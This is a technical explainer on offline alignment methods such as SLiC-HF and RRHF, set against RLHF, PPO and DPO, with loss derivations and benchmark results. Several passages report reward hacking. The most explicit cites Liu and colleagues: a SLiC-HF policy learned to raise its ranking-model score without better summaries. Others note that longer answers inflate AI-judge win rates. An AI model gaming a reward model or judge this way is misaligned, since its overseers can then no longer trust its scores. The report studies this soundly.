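# KTO, ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF: Aligning Language Models with Human Feedback without Online Reinforcement Learning

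## What does RLHF do, and what does an offline objective replace?

KTO, ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF are four methods for training a large language model on human judgments of its answers. The names stand for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, Rank Responses to align Human Feedback, and Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback. All four appeared between April 2023 and March 2024 as simpler substitutes for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. In RLHF, the model generates new answers throughout training, and an algorithm adjusts the model based on their scores. The four methods instead train the model on a stored set of answers, using an ordinary loss function like those used to train classifiers.

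### Log-probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Products of many small numbers are unwieldy, so practitioners work with logarithms, which add up:

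$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their product is 0.09, and the sequence log-probability is the log of that product, about −2.41. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-probability, here −0.80. The choice matters because each additional token can only lower the sequence log-probability, so a long response tends to have a lower value than a short one, regardless of quality.

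Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts with example responses, often written by people, by raising the log-probability of each response. This works well for teaching the model the right register, such as answering a question instead of continuing it like a web page. But the loss carries no information about bad answers, because at every position it depends only on the probability of the token in the example. Raising that token's probability lowers some others, since probabilities must sum to one, but the loss does not determine which.

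Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) ran a pilot experiment in *ORPO*, fine-tuning OPT-350M on only the preferred answers from a dataset of paired answers and tracking the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers. Both rose together, and sometimes the rejected answer had the higher log-probability. This makes some sense, since two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their tone. OPT-350M is a tiny model, but the SFT loss has the same form at any size.

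SFT also penalises an invented fact in the same way as a slightly wrong synonym, and it pushes the model towards every human example, including the poor ones, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) observed in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that models trained this way give high probability to plausible text but often fail to rank their own outputs by quality.

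### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF supplies the missing information by having people compare answers. In an early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four continuations. Later papers usually describe the three-stage version from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

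RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for which InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts. Later stages use a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy has drifted.

Next comes the reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of nine breaks down into 36 pairs, and each pair has a chosen response, $y_w$, and a rejected one, $y_l$. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r(x, y). To connect such numbers to people's choices, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons:

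$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, which raises the score of the response the person chose relative to the other. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO uses this fact.

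A probabilistic model suits the data because people often disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted the others' choices with about 70% accuracy. Every method in this field, with or without reinforcement learning, learns from similarly noisy judgments.

The last stage optimises the policy against the reward model. The obvious goal, the highest possible reward, is dangerous, since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment and a policy trained hard against it will find responses that score well for bad reasons. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

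$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. For example, a response that is 148 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes 5 nats, which subtracts 0.5 from the reward when β is 0.1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how far it can change to increase the reward.

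According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, most implementations give the reward once, at the end of the response, but apply the KL penalty to each token.

### PPO and its four models

The objective contains an expectation over responses sampled from the policy. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through this sampling because it is a series of discrete choices. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning, and the classical algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

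One round of PPO goes roughly as follows. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the log-probabilities for the KL penalty. A further network, the value model, estimates from each unfinished response how much reward to expect by the end. The gap between what the response earned and what the value model expected gives each token an advantage, $\hat A_t$, positive if the token turned out better than expected. PPO then maximises

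$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, there is nothing further to gain from making a good token more than 1.2 times as probable in one round. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clipping because the unconstrained version leads to destructively large updates. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a cheap approximation to an explicit limit on how far each update may move the policy. After the update the whole round starts again with new samples.

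PPO therefore keeps four models in memory: the policy, value, reward and reference models. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives this count and PPO's many hyperparameters as main arguments for its alternative. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) puts PPO's parameter memory at four times the policy's size, against one times for its own method. The fourfold figure assumes that all four models are the same size, as in the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy and started the value model from the reward model's weights, which lowers the multiple to about two. Sampling is also a burden, because the policy changes after every batch and the responses for the next batch cannot be generated in advance.

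### How DPO removes the reward model

In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that training with a loss on stored preference pairs can target the same optimum as RLHF. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows from a short algebraic derivation.

Start from the objective above, treat r as given, and ask which policy would be best. Flipping the sign and dividing by β turns the maximisation into minimising the average of

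$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, the partition function Z(x), repairs that and adds only a constant that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy must then be

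$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model and reweight each response according to its reward. As a recipe this is useless, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues ran the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

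Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is identical for both responses and cancels. What remains contains nothing but log-probabilities that a computer can calculate. Replacing the unknown optimum with the policy under training gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

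The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, replacing the reward model's score. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that grows the more the implicit reward favors the rejected response. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. As the policy learns to order a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair's weight approaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

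DPO's equivalence with RLHF assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it applies at the optimum, not necessarily during training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, stress that PPO applies its KL penalty at every step while DPO's constraint holds only at the solution, and they think this is why DPO overfits more easily.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It needs no sampling during training, its loss takes about four lines of code, and it became the baseline for nearly every later offline method. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models whose developers used DPO or a close variant, though he thinks it leads to a solid model and seldom to the best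 one.

### Three omissions that are easy to confuse

A method can be "RL-free", "reward-free" or "offline" without being the other two, but people often use these terms interchangeably to describe methods like DPO.

A method without reinforcement learning updates the policy using an ordinary differentiable loss on given responses, with no advantages and no value model. A method without a reward model never uses a separate network to score responses. A method is offline in the strict sense if it uses no fresh samples, so the responses stay fixed while the policy changes. Online training samples responses from the current policy throughout training.

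A method without reinforcement learning can still need a judge model and a round of sampling before training. In the main form of SLiC-HF, the SFT model generates eight candidate responses per prompt, and a ranking or reward model trained on human comparisons sorts them into better and worse. Training then uses the stored results. The paper also tests a "direct" form that trains on the human comparisons themselves, with no judge model or sampling. RRHF usually works like the main form of SLiC-HF. Its candidates come from the model being trained, other models or people, and a reward model ranks them. If people do the ranking, it needs no reward model. KTO and ORPO need neither a judge nor new samples. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and ORPO learns from preference pairs during fine-tuning itself.

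| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reward or ranking model | New samples from the policy | Reference model during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | yes | yes | throughout training | yes |
| DPO | no | no | none needed | yes |
| SLiC-HF, main form | no | yes | once, beforehand | no |
| SLiC-HF, direct form | no | no | none | no |
| RRHF | no | usually | usually once, beforehand | no |
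| KTO | no | no | none needed | yes |
| ORPO | no | no | none needed | no |

Reinforcement learning and online sampling can also be used separately. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, ran PPO's clipped loss on stored responses, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This reinforcement-learning loss needed no reward model or fresh samples, and it performed about as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B. Yuan and colleagues tried a variant of RRHF that samples from the current policy during training, so it is online but uses no reinforcement learning. The controlled comparisons are the place to judge how much fresh samples help.

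In this report, "online" and "offline" describe whether training samples new responses from the policy, but some earlier papers use the words for how human feedback is collected. When Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had moved to the "offline setting", they meant that they collected human labels in large batches. Their PPO training still sampled from the policy constantly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly used "online" for a weekly cycle of new human feedback and retrained models.

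The order in which the methods appeared explains much about their claims. The original SLiC (October 2022) used no human feedback and calibrated a model's probabilities by similarity to reference texts. RRHF (April 2023) and SLiC-HF (May 2023, the same month as DPO) were designed to replace PPO and were compared against it. By the time KTO (February 2024) and ORPO (March 2024) appeared, DPO was the method to improve on. KTO removes DPO's need for paired responses, and ORPO removes its reference model and separate SFT stage.

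### Datasets and benchmarks

A handful of datasets and tests recur in nearly all the evidence.

TL;DR is a summarisation task built from Reddit posts. The version that Stiennon and colleagues released has 123,169 posts with their posters' own summaries, plus 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. Anthropic HH (helpful and harmless) consists of dialogues, each with two model-written replies and a crowdworker's choice of the better one. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, and for the harmlessness set asked workers to provoke the model into harmful replies. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) still used both datasets to compare a new algorithm with PPO.

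The judgments in *UltraFeedback* (2023) come from an AI model. Lambert calls it the first prominent open dataset of this kind and credits it with helping to start the wave of DPO work. Much of what the literature reports as learning from human feedback is actually learning from a language model's imitation of it. The losses work the same way with either kind of feedback.

In AlpacaEval 2, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against its own. A model can easily raise its win rate by writing longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. They corrected for this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, and then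 setting the length term to zero. This narrowed the gap to 41.9% versus 51.6% and improved agreement with human rankings of chatbots. Most later studies quote this length-controlled win rate. The ORPO paper came out a month before the correction, so its AlpacaEval results are raw win rates.

Arena-Hard works similarly but uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 demanding prompts, many of them technical, from 200,000 that users had submitted to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. An AI judge compares each answer with a baseline model's. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), contains 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. Preference researchers use it mainly to check whether training on human preferences has damaged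 a model's reasoning. Each problem has one correct numerical answer, so no judge is needed.

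## How does SLiC-HF calibrate sequence likelihoods?

SLiC-HF trains a language model to give the better of two responses a higher probability than the worse one. It adapts the 2022 method SLiC, which Zhao and colleagues designed for tasks such as summarisation and question generation.

### Likely outputs and good outputs

Fine-tuning data usually has only one reference text for each input, so a fine-tuned model often gives worse outputs higher probabilities than better ones. This affects beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the finished one with the highest probability. With fine-tuned models, keeping more partial outputs improves the results only up to a point, after which they get worse. Practitioners had compensated by adjusting scores for length and blocking repeated phrases.

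SLiC corrects the probabilities instead. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each training input, a similarity measure scores them against the reference text, and further training makes the model's log-probabilities follow the scores. Zhao and colleagues tried four loss functions on four summarisation datasets. The best one depends only on which of two candidates is closer to the reference. It improved the average ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, by 4.27% over the fine-tuned model. A version that required a larger probability gap for a larger similarity gap gained 3.63%. Calibrated models kept improving as the search widened. Removing the length adjustment lowered the fine-tuned model's score by about 5% and the calibrated model's by about 0.1%.

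Newer models have the same problem. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) drew 32 answers per prompt from Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and checked whether the more probable answers were more often correct. For answers to the same prompt, the correlations were spread evenly around zero on every benchmark except the mathematics set MATH500. Across different prompts, the correlation was often positive. A model's probabilities are therefore of some use in predicting which questions it can answer, but of little use in choosing among its answers to a given question. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) applies a similar remedy to machine translation, training a model so that the log-likelihoods of its translations correlate with their quality scores.

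### The SLiC-HF loss

Similarity to a reference is only as good a target as the reference itself. In TL;DR the references are the posters' own summaries, and readers in earlier studies often preferred the output of RLHF models. But the SLiC loss only needs to know which of two candidates is better, and a human judgment can settle that as well as a similarity score can. In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues made this substitution and kept most of the rest:

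$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log P(y^+\mid x)+\log P(y^-\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log P(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)$$

P is the policy's probability, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a target text, such as the human-written summary.

The first term is a hinge loss with margin δ. In the SLiC-HF experiments δ is 1, so the loss reaches zero only when the chosen response is at least e (about 2.7) times as probable as the rejected one. If the chosen summary has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, the rejected summary is ahead by 2 nats, and adding the margin gives a loss of 3. If training moves the two to −38.5 and −39.5, the chosen summary is ahead by exactly 1 and the loss is zero. The first term then contributes no gradient for this pair, and only the second term continues to update the model.

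Until a pair reaches the margin, the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with constant strength. A pair that falls short by 0.1 nats gets the same weight as a pair that falls short by 10. DPO's weight instead shrinks smoothly as the gap grows and never reaches zero. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that when a model can order every training pair correctly, the logistic loss that DPO uses keeps widening the gaps without limit, while the hinge loss stops widening them once they reach the margin.

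The size of the margin determines how early the loss stops acting on a pair. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simplified descendant of SLiC-HF that uses length-normalised log-probabilities and omits the second term. With a margin of 0.4 nats per token, 48% of the training pairs had passed the margin by step 200 and 58% by step 400, and so no longer contributed to the loss. As the margin increased, win rates rose and then fell. If the margin is too small, most pairs drop out before the model has learned much from them, and if it is too large, nearly every pair stays active and the gaps keep growing after the answers have stopped improving. SLiC-HF's margin is small by this standard, since 1 nat is only 0.025 nats per token when both summaries are 40 tokens long.

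The hinge term also compares the responses' raw log-probabilities, whereas DPO compares how much each response's log-probability has changed from the reference model's. If the SFT model already favours the chosen response by 1 nat, the pair provides no training signal at the start. If the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, it starts with a much lower log-probability, because every extra token reduces it, and training has to close the whole gap. People often prefer the longer of two summaries, so this may be one reason SLiC-HF's outputs get longer.

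### Staying close without a second model

The second term in the loss, weighted by λ, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. It replaces RLHF's KL penalty, which requires keeping a frozen copy of the SFT model in memory. Earlier training on the same kind of text had already reduced this loss, so the loss rises if the policy makes those texts improbable, which discourages the policy from drifting far from the SFT model. This constraint is looser than a KL penalty because it acts directly only on the probability of the target texts, not on whatever else the policy might write.

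The choice of regularisation made little difference in practice. In the original SLiC, Zhao and colleagues measured gains of 4.06% with the fine-tuning loss and 4.09% with a KL penalty. About 85% of the gain remained with neither. In a follow-up by largely the same team, *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried values of λ from 0 to 500 on TL;DR. The win rate, as judged by an AI, stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%. This is hard to explain, since one would expect the fine-tuning term to dominate the other at 500.

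The regularization term does affect the probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on TL;DR in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. The log-probability of the chosen summaries rose steadily under SLiC-HF, while under DPO both the chosen and rejected summaries tended to become less probable. They write the loss with the chosen response as $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which makes such a rise more likely.

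### Two ways to get the pairs

SLiC-HF-direct, which trains on the stored human comparisons, is about as easy to run as fine-tuning. But other models wrote most of the summaries in those comparisons, and these summaries may be quite unlike the policy's own.

In SLiC-HF-sample-rank, the main form, a judge model sorts eight of the SFT model's own summaries for each post. Zhao and colleagues built two such judges, both from T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters:

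- The reward model reads one summary and answers "Good" or "Bad". The probability of "Good" is the summary's score, and pairs of higher- and lower-scoring summaries become training data.
- The ranking model reads two summaries and picks one. It runs a knockout tournament: eight summaries play four matches, the winners play two, and a final decides the best. The seven matches yield seven pairs of a winner and a loser.

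The ranking model matched human choices on 73.23% of held-out comparisons, and the reward model on 71.34%. Zhao and colleagues think the ranking model did better because it uses a pairwise format, the same form in which people gave their judgments.

A tournament produces an uneven dataset, in which the overall winner appears in three pairs, always as the chosen response, while half of the candidates appear only once, as losers. Liu and colleagues compared the full tournament with using only its four first-round matches, though they trained with DPO's loss. The full tournament raised the win rate from 88.6% to 90.7% according to the ranking model, but both methods scored about 68.5% according to a separate AI judge.

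### Results on TL;DR

The main experiments used T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, as the policy. The win rate is the share of posts for which the ranking model ranked the policy's summary above the human-written one.

| Training | Average words | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further SFT on human-preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples, by ranking model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
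| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, by reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, by ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The most informative comparison is between two models trained on eight samples per post, sorted by the same ranking model. The one that imitated only the best sample had a win rate of 65.43%, while SLiC-HF, which also learned from the lower-ranked samples, reached 86.21%. The loss did not need human-written references, since using the best-ranked sample as $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gave a win rate of 85.51%. Sampling 64 summaries per post instead of eight made almost no difference (86.41%), but an 11-billion-parameter policy reached 96.10%, up from 62.34% after SFT alone.

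These win rates come from the same ranking model that labelled the training pairs, so a policy could raise them by learning that model's quirks. This may explain some of the ranking model's lead over the reward model. Human raters are a better check. Zhao and colleagues showed crowdworkers four summaries of each of 100 posts, with three raters per post. The raters chose SLiC-HF's summary as the best for 73% of posts, the human reference for 13%, and the SFT model and the model with further SFT for 5% each. SLiC-HF's average quality was 3.82 out of 5, against 3.32 for further SFT. Its summaries were longer than the others, but it still did better when the team compared summaries of similar length relative to the reference.

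As the direct variant trained, its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer and never reached a stable length. The sample-rank variant did converge. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the direct variant didn't because it trained on summaries by other models, which were too unlike what the policy would write. Its 82.92% comes from a checkpoint chosen by the ranking model, so the direct variant still relied on that model even though it doesn't need it for training.

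### Was it better than PPO?

The paper compares SLiC-HF with the 6-billion-parameter PPO summariser of Stiennon and colleagues. Human raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34%, a statistically significant margin, when the ranking model had sorted its samples. When the reward model sorted them instead, the margin was 56% to 44% and not significant, which is still a good result for a policy about an eighth of the size.

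The two systems differ in their base model, size and judge as well as in the loss, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm. Zhao and colleagues considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly, so instead of running it they used the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released. The starting points may have differed too. Raters preferred the T5 SFT model to Stiennon and colleagues' SFT model by 56% to 44% before either had any preference training. That lead was not significant either, but it is the same as SLiC-HF's lead over PPO when SLiC-HF used the reward model. On these figures, switching from PPO to SLiC-HF brought no improvement that the raters could detect unless SLiC-HF used the ranking model.

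SLiC-HF also used an 11-billion-parameter judge, while PPO used a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Size alone is probably not the explanation, because the judges' accuracy was similar. The pairwise format might matter more. It suits SLiC-HF, which only needs a judgment of which summary is better, while PPO needs a score for each summary.

Differences in summary length also complicate the comparison with PPO. SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 36.9 words with the ranking model and 38.4 with the reward model, against 33.0 for PPO. With length controlled, SLiC-HF's win rate was similar to PPO's. The evidence supports calling SLiC-HF competitive with a good PPO system from 2020 on one summarisation task, but not calling it better.

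### Retests, and other losses with the same name

Liu and colleagues retested both variants using Google's PaLM 2-L, which was not used in training, as the judge. They added dialogues from Anthropic HH and a version of the hinge loss that uses DPO's log-ratios to a reference model. Their SLiC differed slightly from the original in having no fine-tuning term and a margin of 20 nats instead of 1. All figures are percentage win rates against the reference text.

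| Loss | Pairs | TL;DR, ranking model | TL;DR, AI judge | HH, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, as in SLiC-HF | human comparisons | 86.9 | 60.5 | 15.7 |
| Hinge, as in SLiC-HF | ranked samples | 90.2 | 67.3 | 30.7 |
| Hinge with reference model | human comparisons | 83.9 | 66.6 | 22.9 |
| Hinge with reference model | ranked samples | 88.0 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| Logistic with reference model (DPO) | human comparisons | 84.4 | 67.7 | 24.0 |
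| Logistic with reference model (DPO) | ranked samples | 88.6 | 69.0 | 39.6 |

On TL;DR, the original hinge loss scored higher than DPO's loss with the ranking model but lower with the AI judge. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy had learned to raise its ranking-model score without writing better summaries. This result casts doubt on the high win rates in the SLiC-HF paper, especially for the direct variant, which was 7 points behind DPO with the AI judge.

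The table also suggests that the weakness comes more from the lack of a reference model than from the shape of the hinge loss. When the training pairs were human comparisons, adding a reference model to the hinge loss closed 6 points of the 7-point gap on TL;DR and most of the gap on HH. Changing the hinge to a logistic curve then added only about 1 point. Tang and colleagues likewise found that losses of different shapes did about equally well at summarisation once they had tuned the strength of each. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), replacing DPO's logistic curve with a hinge raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.2 points and the length-controlled rate by 1.35.

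Later work uses the name SLiC for different losses, so readers need to check which one is meant. Tang and colleagues use "SLiC" for the hinge loss with a reference model and leave out the fine-tuning term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a similar formula as "SLiC-HF" and implements it with the hinge option of the DPO trainer in TRL, a software library for preference training. That loss needs a second copy of the model, which SLiC-HF had removed. Wu and colleagues used the version without a reference model, and it did worse than DPO in three of their four model set-ups. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found SLiC weaker than DPO when they tested KTO.

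## How does RRHF learn from a ranking of responses?

RRHF trains a model on several ranked responses to each prompt. Like SLiC-HF, it compares the model's own log-probabilities for the responses and uses no reference model, but it divides each log-probability by the response's length and has no margin.

### From a ranked list to a loss

RRHF starts with k responses to a prompt, from any mix of models and people, and a score $r_i$ for each from a reward model or human labelers. The ranking loss compares the responses' length-normalised log-probabilities under the policy, $p_i$, and adds up the cases in which a worse response has the higher value:

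$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\ p_i-p_j)$$

Suppose that responses A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, have values of −0.9, −0.7 and −1.2. B's value exceeds A's by 0.2, so this pair adds 0.2 to the loss. The other two pairs are in the right order and add nothing. The gradient raises A, lowers B and does not act on C. Six responses make 15 pairs, and a badly misplaced response receives a gradient from every pair in which it is out of order.

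The loss uses only the order of the scores, so a small difference in score counts as much as a large one. PPO, by contrast, uses the size of the reward. RRHF also needs no value model, because it compares each response with the others to the same prompt.

The second term is the SFT loss on the highest-scoring response, and Yuan and colleagues add the two terms with equal weight. With one response per prompt, the ranking loss is zero and RRHF is the same as SFT.

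RRHF has no KL penalty, so only the SFT term works against drift in the policy. Yuan and colleagues argue that RRHF doesn't need a penalty because it samples responses before training rather than during it. Using fixed responses does make it harder for the policy to exploit the reward model, which never scores anything new, but it doesn't stop the policy from drifting.

### The missing margin

RRHF's ranking loss reaches zero as soon as the order is right, however small the lead, while SLiC-HF's stays above zero until the chosen response leads by a set margin. In the example, values of −0.79 for A and −0.80 for B are enough for RRHF. If both responses have 50 tokens, A is then only about 1.6 times as probable as B. After that, only the SFT term continues to train the model, by raising the probability of the best response. The ranking loss returns only if this puts a pair in the wrong order.

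The ranking loss came from work on summarising news articles. Seven months before SLiC, *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) ranked a model's candidate summaries by ROUGE and trained the model to give higher-ranked summaries higher probabilities. Between the best and worst candidates for each article, the starting model gave the better one the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, and BRIO's training raised this to 79.6%.

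Unlike RRHF, BRIO used a margin that grew with the distance in rank, so a summary had to score at least λ higher than the one ranked just below it and 2λ higher than the one after that. Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because they got good results without it and tuning λ took time. They also weighted the ranking loss far less than BRIO did, where the best weight was 100 times that of the ordinary fine-tuning loss. In preliminary RRHF runs, weights of 10 and 100 did worse than equal weighting.

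### Results on Anthropic HH

The main experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each HH prompt, Yuan and colleagues sampled four responses from Alpaca and added the chosen and rejected responses from the dataset. A public reward model trained on HH ranked all six. The same reward model then scored the trained policies' responses to test prompts.

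| Source of responses | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Rejected responses in HH | −1.48 |
| Chosen responses in HH | −1.24 |
| Alpaca, no further training | −1.18 |
| Alpaca with PPO | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, best of four samples | −0.97 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, random sampling | −0.96 |

The two RRHF rows differ in how Alpaca generated its four candidates. Diverse beam search looks for probable responses that differ from one another, while random sampling draws each token according to its probability. PPO used the same random-sampling settings, so the closest comparison is between RRHF with random sampling (−0.96) and PPO (−1.03).

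These differences are small. PPO's gain over plain Alpaca is 0.15, while the rewards of the training candidates had a standard deviation of about 0.66. The reward model is also a rough measure of human preference, since it agreed with the human choice on only 68.5% of test pairs.

Human raters showed no clear preference between RRHF and PPO. In 100 comparisons with PPO, RRHF with diverse beam search won 27, tied 48 and lost 25. It won 59 comparisons against the dataset's chosen responses and lost 11. The sample was small, and two raters gave the same verdict on only 57.7% of the pairs they both judged. The PPO result is compatible with RRHF winning about 40% to 65% of non-tied comparisons.

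The PPO baseline may also have been weak. Yuan and colleagues took its hyperparameters from a software library's recipe for a different model with 6 billion parameters. PPO did much better in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), who trained Llama-2-7B on HH and scored it with a reward model not used in training. Their tuned PPO scored 0.718, against 0.532 for SFT and 0.523 for RRHF. Even before tuning, PPO scored 0.706, so tuning alone cannot explain the gap. Xu and colleagues give no details of how they trained RRHF, whose results depend heavily on the choice of candidate responses.

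### Does RRHF imitate best-of-n sampling?

In best-of-n sampling, a model generates n answers to a prompt and a reward model selects the one to show. This works well but multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as a way to learn this selection during training, so the model only has to generate one answer afterwards. As evidence, they report that a trained model's average reward comes close to the average reward of the best candidate for each training prompt. They test this in runs with other candidates.

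| Starting model | Candidates | Average candidate | Best candidate | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | own samples and dataset pair | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | own samples and dataset pair | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca | own samples only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca | dataset pair only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | second round of samples and dataset pair | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
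| Alpaca | third round of samples and dataset pair | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

In the first four rows, the trained model ends up within 0.07 of the best candidates. In the fourth row, learning from the dataset's own responses lowered Alpaca's score from −1.18 to −1.31. LLaMA, which started at −1.89, also ended at −1.31. RRHF therefore pulls a model towards the best response in its data even if the model already writes better ones, as imitation would but direct maximisation of the reward would not. This may also explain the poor score that Xu and colleagues reported, if they trained on the dataset's pairs alone.

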